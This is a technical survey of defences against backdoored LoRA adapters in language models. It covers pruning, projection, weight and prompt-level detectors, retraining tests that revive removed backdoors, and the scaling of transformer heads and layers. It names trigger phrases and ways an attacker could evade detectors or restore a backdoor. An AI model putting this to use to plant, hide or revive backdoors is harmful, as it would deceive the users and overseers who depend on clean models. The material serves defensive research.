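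Perplexity would have been a poor substitute for this test. Projection had the lowest perplexity of the defences that Fu and Gao compared on the main adapter, but the highest of the edits that kept part of the adapter with the heading. Its perplexity there was 12.9, compared with 10.5 for cutting the two channels most sensitive to the trigger.

### Harm to clean adapters

Most people who clean an adapter won't know whether it was poisoned, so a defence's effect on clean adapters matters too. By the formula above, Fu and Gao's clean adapter kept only about a quarter of its concise style after projection.

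The user would not have spotted the problem from the size of the edit or the perplexity. The edit reduced the size of B by 23%, not much more than the 19% it removed from the main poisoned adapter. Perplexity on general reference answers improved from 75.5 to 40.7 because those answers were long, like the base model's own, and the adapter moved closer to them as it forgot what it had learned.

### Screening adapters before pruning

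If cleaning does this much harm, a user needs some evidence of poisoning first. One approach is to look for it in the weights. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compute five numbers from the update BA of each of the four attention projections in one layer. With σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ as the singular values of the update, the numbers are:

- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the overall size of the update
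- the concentration σ₁/Σσᵢ, which is high when one direction dominates
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate
- the kurtosis of the update's entries, which is high when a few entries are extreme

All five depend only on the product BA, so an attacker can't alter them by mixing the rank channels. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, turns the 20 numbers into a score. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained one classifier for each of three base models, on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, and tested it on 50 more of each. None of the three classifiers made an error.

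That result doesn't show whether the detector would catch an unfamiliar attack, because the poisoned test adapters used the same two triggers as the training ones, the token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". The researchers also assume that the attacker doesn't try to evade the detector. By the earlier formula, finding no false alarms among 50 clean adapters is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 5.8%.

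Even a much lower false-positive rate would be a problem on a large public site. Suppose a site holds 100,000 adapters, 100 of them poisoned, and the detector catches every poisoned one but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 1,099 adapters, of which 999 are clean. If users ran projection on everything flagged, they would damage about ten good adapters for each bad one they repaired.

Lelle's results suggest that weight-based detectors also need recalibrating for each base model. Lelle measured how uneven the size of the update was across modules. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this measure separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) On the seven-billion-parameter version, the AUC fell to 0.65 because the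 random seed used in training affected the weights more than the poison did. On Llama 3.2 1B, it fell to 0.56, although other statistics based on the size of the update still worked.

Testing behaviour generalised better. Lelle put different phrases in front of malicious prompts and recorded how often each phrase got the prompts past the filter. Lelle then used two statistics to flag adapters, one for backdoors that respond to only a few of the phrases and one for backdoors that respond to many. When the phrases included some close to the trigger, detection was perfect on 34 adapters. Without such phrases, the method caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters with no false alarms, and the same thresholds worked on the larger Qwen model and on Llama. But the first statistic failed completely for the longer trigger about an admin token.

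LoRAScan checks each prompt instead of the whole adapter. It rejects prompts that cause the spikes in A's output described earlier, so after a false alarm the user loses one answer but the adapter is unchanged. Setup takes 40 clean prompts and about 12 seconds, and each check takes about 30 milliseconds. Across 12,475 triggered and 12,475 clean prompts, it missed 1.5% of the triggered prompts and wrongly rejected 3.4% of the clean ones.

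LoRAScan raises more false alarms than intended. Obidov and colleagues set its threshold so that about one clean prompt in 1,000 would exceed it if the scores followed a bell curve, but the actual rate was over 30 times that. The rate was highest for Llama-2 adapters with a planted insult, where LoRAScan rejected 7.3% of clean prompts. All 75 adapters tested were poisoned, so the results don't show how often LoRAScan would interrupt someone using a clean one. Obidov and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could try to train an adapter with a penalty that smooths out the spikes.

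## Whether a removed backdoor comes back

Fine-tuning on clean examples often fails to overwrite a backdoor. Most of the backdoors in Kim and colleagues' tests survived training on 100 clean examples. Many pruning defences end with this kind of fine-tuning, both to repair damage to task performance and to overwrite what remains of the backdoor.

More data doesn't reliably solve the problem. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the small image network of LLaVA-1.5 on 1,000 clean examples, and the attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 83% for five of six captioning backdoors. On Qwen3-VL, the same fine-tuning cut one backdoor's ASR from 97.5% to 0.2%, but the model's score on ordinary questions about images fell from 83.6 to 8.7. Pruning neurons with low activation before fine-tuning also gave uneven results, leaving the ASR on LLaVA captioning at 0.6% for one attack and 86.9% for another.

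Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* that common backdoor attacks lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of clean training.

### Why low-rank fine-tuning leaves a backdoor in place

In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) studied what happens when a user trains a clean adapter on a model whose own weights contain the backdoor. The same situation arises when someone merges a poisoned adapter into its base model and then trains a new adapter.

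They analyse a simple linear classifier with weights W + sΔW, where ΔW is the clean adapter's update and s is its scale, normally α/r. The classifier resists the trigger if the correct label scores higher than the attacker's label on a triggered input. This is guaranteed when

s > (ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)) × (σ_W / σ_Δ)

Here σ_W and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of W and ΔW, and ρ_bd is the strength of the backdoor. The quantity ρ_cl measures how strongly the update supports the correct label on clean inputs, and ρ_tr measures how far the trigger can disturb that support. The formula requires ρ_cl to be larger than ρ_tr.

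If ρ_bd is 0.4, ρ_cl is 0.5, ρ_tr is 0.1 and σ_W is 20 times σ_Δ, the threshold is 20, ten times the usual scale of 16/8 = 2 in Luong and Chen's BERT experiments. Raising ρ_tr to 0.3 doubles the threshold to 40.

The published proof requires ρ_bd to be an upper limit on the backdoor's strength, but the stated assumption makes it a lower limit. The argument works if ρ_bd is instead defined as the actual strength on a given input.

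Luong and Chen's measurements suggest that ordinary adapters fall well below the threshold. In BERT and the related model RoBERTa, the adapter's largest singular value was far below that of the original weights in every layer. The adapter also needed little further training to perform the task. For example, one poisoned BERT model already classified 86% of customer reviews correctly before fine-tuning.

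Their method, RoRA, makes three changes to ordinary low-rank training:

- It randomly switches off about 10% of the pretrained weights during training, so that the adapter has to learn more of the task itself.
- It adds the penalty λ(‖UᵀB‖² + ‖AV‖²), where the columns of U and V are the output and input singular vectors of W. This discourages the adapter from reusing W's directions, which may include the trigger's.
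- After training, it scales up the update in the top three layers until its largest singular value matches that of W.

The penalty can work as intended only if U and V contain just the leading singular vectors. If they contain all the singular vectors of an invertible W, the penalty equals λ(‖B‖² + ‖A‖²), which only shrinks the adapter.

Luong and Chen tested two triggers, the rare word "mn" and the sentence "I watched this 3D movie". The results for classifying film reviews were:

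| Model and trigger | ASR, full fine-tuning | ASR, ordinary adapter | ASR, RoRA | Accuracy, ordinary adapter | Accuracy, RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word | 77.6% | 99.7% | 7.5% | 92.0% | 92.5% |
| BERT, sentence | 68.2% | 100% | 10.5% | 92.5% | 91.7% |
| RoBERTa, word | 13.8% | 99.7% | 6.5% | 95.7% | 96.0% |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 9.4% | 87.1% | 17.1% | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| LLaMA, word | 33.7% | 100% | 2.3% | 95.9% | 93.7% |
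| LLaMA, sentence | 14.2% | 100% | 11.9% | 96.1% | 94.3% |

RoRA did worse on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. The sentence trigger still worked 60.1% of the time on BERT and 74.9% on RoBERTa. After full fine-tuning, every CoLA backdoor still worked at least 98% of the time, which supports Luong and Chen's view that low rank isn't the only problem.

Most of the benefit seems to come from switching off pretrained weights. On LLaMA, that step alone cut ASR from 100% to 23.0% for the word trigger and 12.8% for the sentence trigger, while the penalty alone left ASR at 77.5% and 98.4%. Switching off 5% of the weights instead of 10% left the word trigger working 54.1% of the time, and a defender without the trigger couldn't see the difference.

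The comparison also favours RoRA somewhat, because Luong and Chen report its best result over several runs and take the figures for ordinary adapters and full fine-tuning from an earlier paper. These choices are unlikely to explain a drop from 100% to 2.3%. All the tests used classifiers, which is a larger limitation for someone cleaning a chat adapter.

### Retraining on five poisoned examples

When ASR is zero after pruning, the backdoor may be gone, or it may just be too weak to work. Fu and Gao tried to tell these cases apart with a reactivation test:

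1. Merge the cleaned adapter into the base model.
2. Attach a new rank-8 adapter.
3. Train the new adapter on five poisoned examples, and measure ASR after each pass over them (an epoch).

They gave the same training to the untouched base model and to a clean adapter. These are the main results for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Starting point | ASR after one epoch | ASR after two epochs | Loss in first epoch |
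|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0% | 100% | 2.27 |
| Poisoned adapter with B set to zero | 0% | 100% | 2.27 |
| One direction projected out of B | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Null-space projection, strongest component | 97.2% | 100% | 0.69 |
| Null-space projection, measured directions | 91.7% | 100% | 0.48 |
| Clean adapter, 1,000 examples | 0% | 41.7% | 3.02 |

Pruning rank channels did no better than projection. ASR returned to between 91.7% and 100% after one epoch, whether Fu and Gao chose the channels by activation, by trigger sensitivity or at random.

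One epoch of training on five examples isn't enough to teach the behaviour to the base model, which never had the backdoor. A cleaned model that reaches 100% in one epoch must therefore have started with an advantage, most likely from what remains of the old backdoor.

After two epochs, the base model also reaches 100%. A cleaned model with the same score may have relearned the backdoor from scratch, so the result doesn't show whether any of the original backdoor remained. It measures only how easily a model learns the behaviour, and a score below 100% means something in the model hinders the new training.

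The loss measures the head start more finely. At a loss of 0.40, the model typically assigns each token of the planted answer a probability of about 67%, compared with 10% at a loss of 2.27.

The one-epoch boundary depends on the backdoor. When the planted answer was a phishing paragraph in Chinese, the base model reached 25% after one epoch, while the projected adapter reached 100%. Anyone repeating the test therefore needs to run the base model each time too.

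### What projection leaves behind

Removing one direction from each module left 58.3% of the length of the trigger difference, the change that the trigger makes to the adapter's output, or about 34% of its squared length. This is evidently too little to produce the planted answer but enough to make it easy to relearn. The remainder is also robust to rounding. After Fu and Gao rounded the projected B to only 2 bits per number, ASR still returned to 91.7% in one epoch.

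They then removed more directions, one per round, from both the output side (B) and the input side (A):

| Directions removed per side | Trigger difference left | Fall in size of B | ASR after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.3% | 19.1% | 100% |
| 2 | 36.6% | 30.5% | 100% |
| 3 | 28.4% | 40.3% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 22.7% | 49.3% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 16.9% | 57.8% | 8.3% |
| 6 | 12.4% | 66.8% | 0% |

ASR was 100% in every row after two epochs. The first row's one-epoch result conflicts with a repeat that used 50 prompts and three random seeds, where removing one direction from each side gave an ASR of 48.7%. The difference may be because the repeat used a different adapter.

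Also editing the input side made little difference. After one epoch, ASR was 16.7% when five directions were removed from B alone and 8.3% with the two-sided edit, a difference of one answer on 12 prompts.

The input side should matter more to someone who continues to train the original A and B without merging them. Projection edits B but leaves A able to respond to the trigger. For one token with input x, the gradient for B is

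∂L/∂B = (α/r) g(Ax)ᵀ

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the module's output. Along the removed direction u, this gives (α/r)(uᵀg)(Ax)ᵀ. If A responds to the trigger and an output along u would make the planted answer more likely, the first training step starts to restore that direction.

Fu and Gao prove this and confirm that the gradient along u was above zero in all 168 modules. This is weak evidence of a leftover, since the same would be true of almost any direction. The size of the gradient is more informative. On average, u accounted for 3.47% of the squared gradient, which they report as 31 times the share of a random direction. But their baseline of 1/896 applies only to modules with 896 outputs. Averaged over the modules' actual widths, a random direction would account for about 0.28%, so the ratio is closer to 12.

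*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports a different kind of trace. The researchers planted decoys in models that already had an unknown backdoor. Planting the decoy alone erased the unknown backdoor in about 56% of 115 experiments, and training the decoy away erased it in nearly all the rest. Yet in a model that had gone back to answering normally, words connected with the old trigger still appeared among the predictions read from intermediate layers. The researchers illustrate this with a single model, and such traces don't prove that the backdoor would be easier to relearn.

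### Ruling out the size of the weights

Removing each extra direction from the adapter also shrinks its update, so the results might be due to the update's size rather than the remaining trigger difference. Fu and Gao tested this by changing size and content separately. The size of ΔW, measured in the same way as the size of B, was 4.4 for the poisoned adapter and 10.1 for the clean one.

| Adapter before retraining | Size of ΔW | ASR after one epoch | ASR after two epochs |
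|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, with random noise added | 10.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Poisoned, with B shuffled or rotated | 4.4 | 0% | 100% |
| Clean | 10.1 | 0% | 41.7% |
| Clean, with B rotated at random | 10.1 | 0% | 100% |

The rotation changes B without a matching change to A, so it scrambles what the adapter does. The rotated poisoned adapter is larger than the projected one (size 3.5), but starting from it did not help retraining restore the backdoor faster. The noisy adapter is as large as the clean one but gave no protection. Size therefore can't explain how fast the backdoor returns. The noise result is less surprising, because that test started from an adapter that still had its backdoor.

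The bottom two rows concern resistance to new poison. Rotating the clean adapter preserved its size and all its singular values, but the resistance disappeared. To a first approximation, adding an update ΔW changes the loss on the poisoned examples by

⟨G, ΔW⟩ = the sum of all products GᵢⱼΔWᵢⱼ

where G is the gradient of that loss at the base model's weights. A clean adapter that has learned to answer such prompts properly makes this sum positive, so the planted answer starts out less likely. Over random rotations, the sum averages zero. Deleting parts of a poisoned adapter can at best return the user to the base model, which learns the backdoor in two epochs.

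### Filling the space with a clean adapter

Fu and Gao's remedy has two stages. The defender first removes six directions from both sides of every module in a single pass:

B′ = (I − UUᵀ)B and A′ = A(I − QQᵀ)

The six columns of U are the main directions in which the adapter's output changes across the calibration endings, and the six columns of Q are the matching input directions. At most two of the original eight ranks remain. The defender then takes a clean reference adapter, removes the part of its output that overlaps with what remains of the original adapter, and puts its six strongest components into the empty ranks.

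After the first stage alone, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0% after one epoch of retraining and 100% after two. With the clean filling, ASR on 12 prompts was 0% after one epoch and 25% after two. A larger test with 50 prompts and three seeds gave 1.3% and 43.3%, so the small test underestimated how much of the backdoor returned. Every version reached 100% by the third epoch.

Results varied with the trigger and the model. The filled adapter stayed at 0% after one epoch for all the trigger types tested. After two epochs, it reached 50% for ordinary business phrases and for clauses at the start or middle of a sentence, and 100% for double negatives and for triggers that need two clauses. On InternLM2.5-1.8B, when six directions were removed without the filling, the rate returned to 100% in one epoch. Fu and Gao attribute this to the model's design, which packs the query, key and value projections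 into one matrix with a single rank-8 adapter.

The first stage removes about two thirds of B's size, and the product BA keeps only about 9% of its squared size. By the available measures, the pruned adapter is hard to distinguish from one with B set to zero. Perplexity on clean answers was 24.1, compared with 24.6 for the zeroed adapter, and both behaved the same way under retraining.

The filling improves perplexity to 6.5, but about 98% of the filled adapter's squared size comes from the clean reference. The reference alone, trained on 1,000 clean examples, had a perplexity of 6.1 and reached 42.0% after two epochs in the larger test. When the reference was trained on 100 clean examples, the filled adapter had a perplexity of 6.9 and reached 81.3%. A clean adapter trained on 100 examples, without filling, had a perplexity of 6.7 and reached 76.0%.

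A user who can train a suitable reference could therefore use that reference and discard the suspicious adapter. The two-stage method is worthwhile only if the ranks left after pruning still hold a skill that the reference lacks. The fixed heading is Fu and Gao's clearest example of such a skill, but they don't report whether it survives the two-stage method.

### Relearning tests in other fields

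Researchers were testing defences by retraining before they used the method on adapters. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) retrained cleaned image classifiers for five epochs on 1,000 images, only a few of them poisoned. Classifiers cleaned by adversarial neuron pruning returned to an ASR of about 82% on average. The ASR stayed low for classifiers that had never been poisoned and for poisoned ones that the researchers had fine-tuned on triggered images with the correct labels. A defender who knows the trigger can apparently remove a backdoor more durably.

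Min and colleagues found that this training moved the weights further from the poisoned model than other defences did. They built a defence that imitates this training without using the real trigger. Their defence held up better under retraining, though *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) notes that it somewhat reduces clean accuracy.

Yang and colleagues report a better result for projection than Fu and Gao do. On LLaVA-1.5, 50 poisoned examples restored a high ASR after two kinds of pruning, but ASR rose much more slowly after their projection method. It removes several directions per matrix, which may explain the difference. They didn't test a clean model for comparison, so we can't tell whether the backdoor still returned faster than a clean model would learn it.

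Machine unlearning, which tries to make a model forget particular facts or data, has a similar problem. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether retraining recovers knowledge that was still in the model or teaches it again. They made a model forget a set of facts, retrained it on 80% of them and tested it on the other 20%. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.6% originally, 28.7% after a standard unlearning method and 54.6% after retraining. The retraining hadn't covered the tested facts, so most of that knowledge must still have been in the model.

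Xiao and colleagues trace this to the directions in which the model's activations vary most. Unlearning mainly changes these directions, and retraining restores them fastest. Their approximate formula for the share of a change that retraining undoes is

share recovered ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance along the direction, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. If retraining undoes 90% of the change along a direction with a variance of 1, it undoes only about 2% where the variance is 0.01. Their best method, which works on the low-variance directions, scored 31.6% after retraining. Much of that gain came from an existing technique that had already lowered the score to 37.2%.

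This is a reason to distrust any defence that edits only the strongest direction, although Fu and Gao rank directions by the trigger's effect rather than by overall variance. The 80/20 design would also suit backdoors. A tester could clean an adapter with several triggers, retrain it on one trigger and see whether the others return. Fu and Gao had such an adapter but don't report this test.

Other unlearning studies support the use of controls. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) compares each retrained model with one that never saw the forgotten data, which serves the same purpose as Fu and Gao's base model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that some models seemed to resist relearning only because unlearning had severely damaged their general abilities. A reactivation score therefore needs to be read alongside a measure of clean utility.

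### Who could bring a backdoor back

The attack in Fu and Gao's test requires retraining the model, so it doesn't affect someone who cleans an adapter and then only runs it. But in image classifiers, Min and colleagues could reactivate a removed backdoor without changing the weights, by adding small, specially computed changes to triggered images. They needed a retrained copy of the cleaned model to compute these changes. The first version of their attack also fooled clean classifiers, so it partly exploited ordinary weaknesses in image recognition. Text doesn't allow such tiny changes, and these results don't show whether a similar attack would work on a language model.

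An attacker who can train the model directly gains little from any trace of the backdoor left after pruning. The base model learns the backdoor from the same five examples in two epochs, so the trace saves only one short pass. Unlearning is different because an attacker may retrain the model to recover facts they don't have, whereas someone who planted a backdoor already knows the trigger and the answer.

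What is left of the backdoor matters more when the user later fine-tunes the cleaned model on data from other people. An attacker may be able to slip only a few poisoned examples in among many clean ones. Lelle's classifier, which started without a backdoor, needed about 25 poisoned examples to learn one fully, and a leftover could lower that number. Fu and Gao's test doesn't measure this, because all five of its training examples are poisoned.

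Further training might restore some of what a defence removed, even if the data is clean. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models can recover forgotten content when fine-tuned on harmless data that doesn't contain it, mainly because the two have similar syntax. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few examples related to the forgotten topic fully restored the knowledge, while unrelated examples did not. If backdoors behave the same way, harmless text that resembles the trigger or the planted answer would be the riskiest. A user who trains the model further should repeat the ASR test afterwards with any triggers they suspect.

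## How the inside of a transformer changes as models grow

Fu and Gao ran most of their pruning tests on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, while Li and Kim used models with 7 billion and 13 billion. A pruning choice made for one model size can work at another only if the parts it targets still exist and serve similar functions.

### Which dimensions grow

Developers enlarge a transformer by adding layers (depth), lengthening the vector that represents each token (width), adding attention heads, and widening the MLPs. The table shows three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, in which several query heads share one key-value head. The layer and head counts come from *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026), and the widths come from Alibaba's published configurations.

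| Model | Layers | Width | Query heads | Key-value heads | Head dimension | MLP width | Channels in a rank-8 adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24 | 896 | 14 | 2 | 64 | 4,864 | 1,344 |
| 1.5B | 28 | 1,536 | 12 | 2 | 128 | 8,960 | 1,568 |
| 7B | 28 | 3,584 | 28 | 4 | 128 | 18,944 | 1,568 |

Head dimension is the model's width divided by its number of query heads, and it often stays the same as models grow. It is 64 in both the 160- and 410-million-parameter versions of Pythia, a family of research models that Xu (2026) studied in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*. When head dimension changes, a larger model can have fewer heads. Qwen2.5-1.5B has fewer heads per layer than Qwen2.5-0.5B, and Pythia 1B has fewer heads in total than Pythia 410M.

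The person training an adapter chooses its rank, so rank doesn't grow with the model. The 7B model has about 15 times as many parameters as the 0.5B model, but its rank-8 adapter has only 17% more channels than the smaller model's. Each channel is longer, so the adapter grows from 4.4 million parameters to 20.2 million, while its share of the model falls from about 0.9% to about 0.3%.

An adapter of rank r can reach r/d_out of a module's output space. At rank 8, this share falls from 0.89% at a width of 896 to 0.20% at a width of 4096. A defender who picks directions at random from the whole space will therefore do even worse on a wide model. But a defender who works inside the column space of B still has only eight dimensions to search, so width alone gives no reason to expect the backdoor and the task to separate more cleanly within that space.

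Because MLPs get wider as models grow, a defender should state a pruning setting as a fraction rather than a count. Pruning two of an adapter's eight channels removes a quarter of them at any model width, whereas pruning 1,700 neurons per layer removes 35% of an MLP in the 0.5B model and 9% in the 7B model.

### How many heads a model can lose

Evidence that many attention heads are dispensable goes back to *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* by Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), who tested a translation model with 16 heads per attention layer and a version of BERT with 144 heads. In the translation model's encoder, removing a single head made a statistically significant difference for only eight of the 96 heads, and four of those eight removals improved the translations. When they removed heads across the whole model, starting with the least important, they could cut about 20% from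 the translation model and 40% from BERT before performance dropped sharply.

Testing attention heads one at a time can overstate how many a model can do without, because some heads duplicate each other's function, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*.

More recent work gives a reason why some heads are dispensable. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head that finds nothing relevant still has to put its weight somewhere, and it often puts it on the first token. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, scored each head by its average weight on that token and removed the highest scorers. They compared this with structured versions of Wanda and magnitude pruning, using average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests:

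| Model | Share pruned | Accuracy before | First-token score | Wanda | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 64.8% | 64.1% | 59.4% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 64.9% | 64.3% | 61.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 67.3% | 63.1% | 57.2% | 40.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 71.6% | 69.4% | 57.3% | 54.6% |

The ranking depends on the test. On Llama, the first-token score raised perplexity from 7.7 to 20.6, while Wanda raised it only to 10.8.

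Sok and colleagues also removed heads one at a time. Removing heads with high first-token scores made almost no difference in any of the three models they tested this way. Removing low-scoring heads did the most harm in Gemma-3-4B, which they attribute to the model having only 272 heads, compared with 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B and 1,152 in Qwen3-4B. If they are right, the number of heads matters more than the number of parameters, since the Gemma and Qwen models are about the same size. But the models come from different families, so training could also explain the difference.

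*Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) describes a method that removes unhelpful heads from CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. The method removed 31% of the heads in the base model, 34% in the large one and 40% in the largest. Because the larger models have more heads, the number kept still rose, from about 99 to 307.

Spare heads make it easier for a defender to prune without harming the task, but they also make clean accuracy a poorer sign that the pruning removed anything important. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that heads that attend mostly to the first token make up 43% to 78% of all heads in models of around a billion parameters. A head that responds only to a trigger might well look like one of them on clean text. Pruning these heads could then remove a backdoor by luck, but Sok and colleagues didn't test triggers.

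### Which mechanisms recur, and where

The induction head is the best-known component that recurs across model sizes. When token A is followed by B and A appears again later, an induction head attends to the earlier B and makes the model more likely to repeat B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022) found such heads in every model they studied with more than one layer, including a series ranging from 13 million parameters and four layers to 13 billion and 40.

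Induction heads appeared at about the same point in training at every model size, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. At that point the models also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Removing the heads from small models took away much of this ability. Olsson and colleagues had no full set of removals for the large models, so the evidence that induction heads serve the same function in them is mostly correlational.

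*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) traced whole circuits in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Models with at least 160 million parameters used much the same steps. Some attention heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

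The heads that performed a task changed during training. In Pythia-160M, one of the heads that copied the name stopped doing so after about 30 billion tokens, but the model could still do the task because other heads also copied the name. Circuits tended to have more parts in larger models, with correlations between circuit size and model size of 0.6 to 0.9 on the four tasks.

This growth seems to conflict with Xu's finding that removing a few heads, typically three to six, was enough to disrupt induction in models ranging from 124 million parameters to a seven-billion-parameter mixture of experts. But Tigges and colleagues counted every head and MLP needed to reproduce 80% of a model's performance, while Xu counted heads whose removal disrupted induction. Masiak and colleagues found the same difference in adapters, where stopping a backdoor took fewer channels than reproducing it. Xu's evidence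 is also weak for the three largest models, which predicted the right token only 1% to 5% of the time before any removal.

The positions of these heads depend partly on chance. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times with different random seeds and taught it to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text. In one run, removing four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from 84% to 15%. In the other five, Xu's method identified heads in the last three of the eight layers. Removing the same four first-layer heads also halved accuracy in one of those five runs, so the two kinds of solution weren't entirely separate.

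Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured how much attention heads vary between copies of the same model. They trained 50 copies of each of 26 designs, which had 7 million to 124 million parameters, but only five copies of the largest. For each head, they found the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of every other copy. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity fell from 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models.

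Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was more consistent between copies than the heads were, but they used a different similarity measure for each, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Heads from models of different depths also grouped by how far through the stack they were, as a fraction of its depth. This suggests that processing follows a similar order even when the exact positions differ.

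Models from different families are less similar. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* reports that different billion-parameter models use different heads and different kinds of attention pattern to complete a sentence with the right name. Larger models may also compensate more for damage. When *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed the five strongest induction heads from several models, the medium and large versions of GPT-2 compensated the most.

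These findings suggest that a list of heads taken from one model will be of little use on another, even one with the same design. A rule such as "cut the units that respond to the trigger, wherever they are" is more likely to work. Because of compensation, a larger model may also need a wider cut.

A map of what the heads do in one base model could still be used for many adapters. Xu continued training a 124-million-parameter model on a different collection of web text, and the same five heads passed the test for induction before and after. Adapter training is also usually short and leaves the original weights frozen, so the base model's heads should mostly keep their roles. The map wouldn't show where each adapter stores its backdoor, though.

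### Which layers a model can lose

Large models can lose a surprising number of layers. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) pruned models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters and 32 to 80 layers. They removed a block of consecutive layers that barely changed the direction of the residual stream, then repaired the damage with brief low-rank fine-tuning. The best blocks to remove were usually deep in the model, but the final layer had to stay.

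Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, held up until the researchers had removed 45% to 55% of the layers from Llama-2 models, 35% from Mistral-7B, 25% from Phi-2 and 20% from the Qwen models. Beyond those points, scores collapsed to the level of guessing. Larger and deeper models generally tolerated more pruning, although the differences between model families were just as striking. Any amount of pruning hurt mathematical reasoning.

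Pruning can also target smaller units than whole layers. In *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained masks over attention heads and MLP neurons in Qwen3-32B and other models. When they pruned 20%, performance on downstream tasks fell by about 1% in the best case.

Redundancy depends on more than size. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) found that the older LLaMA-13B and OPT-30B stayed competitive until 30% to 40% of the model had been removed, while highly optimised, efficient designs declined sharply before 20%. Gromov and colleagues suggest that small models may be less redundant because developers train them on more data relative to their size. A new 8B model may therefore be harder to prune safely than an old 13B one.

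*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, layers in the second half changed the residual stream much less than those in the first half. Skipping the second-half layers for earlier tokens had little effect on the predictions for later tokens. But for the token the model was about to produce, these layers mattered about as much as the early ones. The researchers conclude that the second half mainly refines the current prediction.

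*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) removed single layers from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, which have 80 layers each, and measured perplexity without any repair. Removing the first layer raised perplexity above 10,000. After the first few layers, the damage increased with depth, the opposite of what one would expect if deep layers were redundant. Late layers help correct small errors in each prediction, which raise perplexity but may not change a multiple-choice score.

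Whether a layer counts as redundant depends on the test used. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) describes recent work on Llama and Qwen in which the layers that seemed redundant changed substantially with the calibration objective. A defender who uses general text to decide which layers an adapter can do without may therefore choose different layers than one who uses the adapter's own task.

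Similar layers need not be adjacent. In 13 models with 1.6 to 14 billion parameters, *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) found between 3.6 and 15.9 times as many highly similar pairs among non-adjacent layers as among adjacent ones. This is less surprising given that a 32-layer model has 465 non-adjacent pairs and only 31 adjacent ones, a ratio of 15. Even so, a defender who only considers removing consecutive layers will miss most of the similar pairs.

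Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict the residual stream of a deeper Qwen model from that of a shallower one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. If backdoors follow this pattern, pruning the adapters in the last eight layers of a 24-layer model would correspond to pruning those in the last 27 layers of an 80-layer model. This is the most useful prediction from the depth studies, but those studies examined ordinary processing rather than planted behaviour.

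Deleting a transformer layer is much more disruptive than deleting an adapter's update to it. Without the layer, the next one receives input it wasn't trained on, whereas deleting the update restores the original layer. But the update might contain the skill the user wants, even if the base model could work without that layer. Results from removing whole layers therefore don't show how many layers of an adapter a user can delete.

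### Very large activations

A few coordinates of a token's vector can be far larger than the rest. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers et al., 2022) described these outlier features in models with up to 13 billion parameters. At around 6.7 billion parameters, the outliers spread to every layer but stayed in as few as six coordinates. Setting those coordinates to zero raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) reported individual values up to 100,000 times larger than typical ones. These values hardly changed with the input and usually occurred at particular positions, such as the first token.

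Outlier activations can distort pruning scores. Under Wanda, a weight of 0.001 on an input coordinate with norm 5,000 scores as highly as a weight of 0.1 on a coordinate with norm 50. Protecting outlier coordinates makes sense when the aim is to preserve the model, but their size doesn't show whether they contribute to the backdoor.

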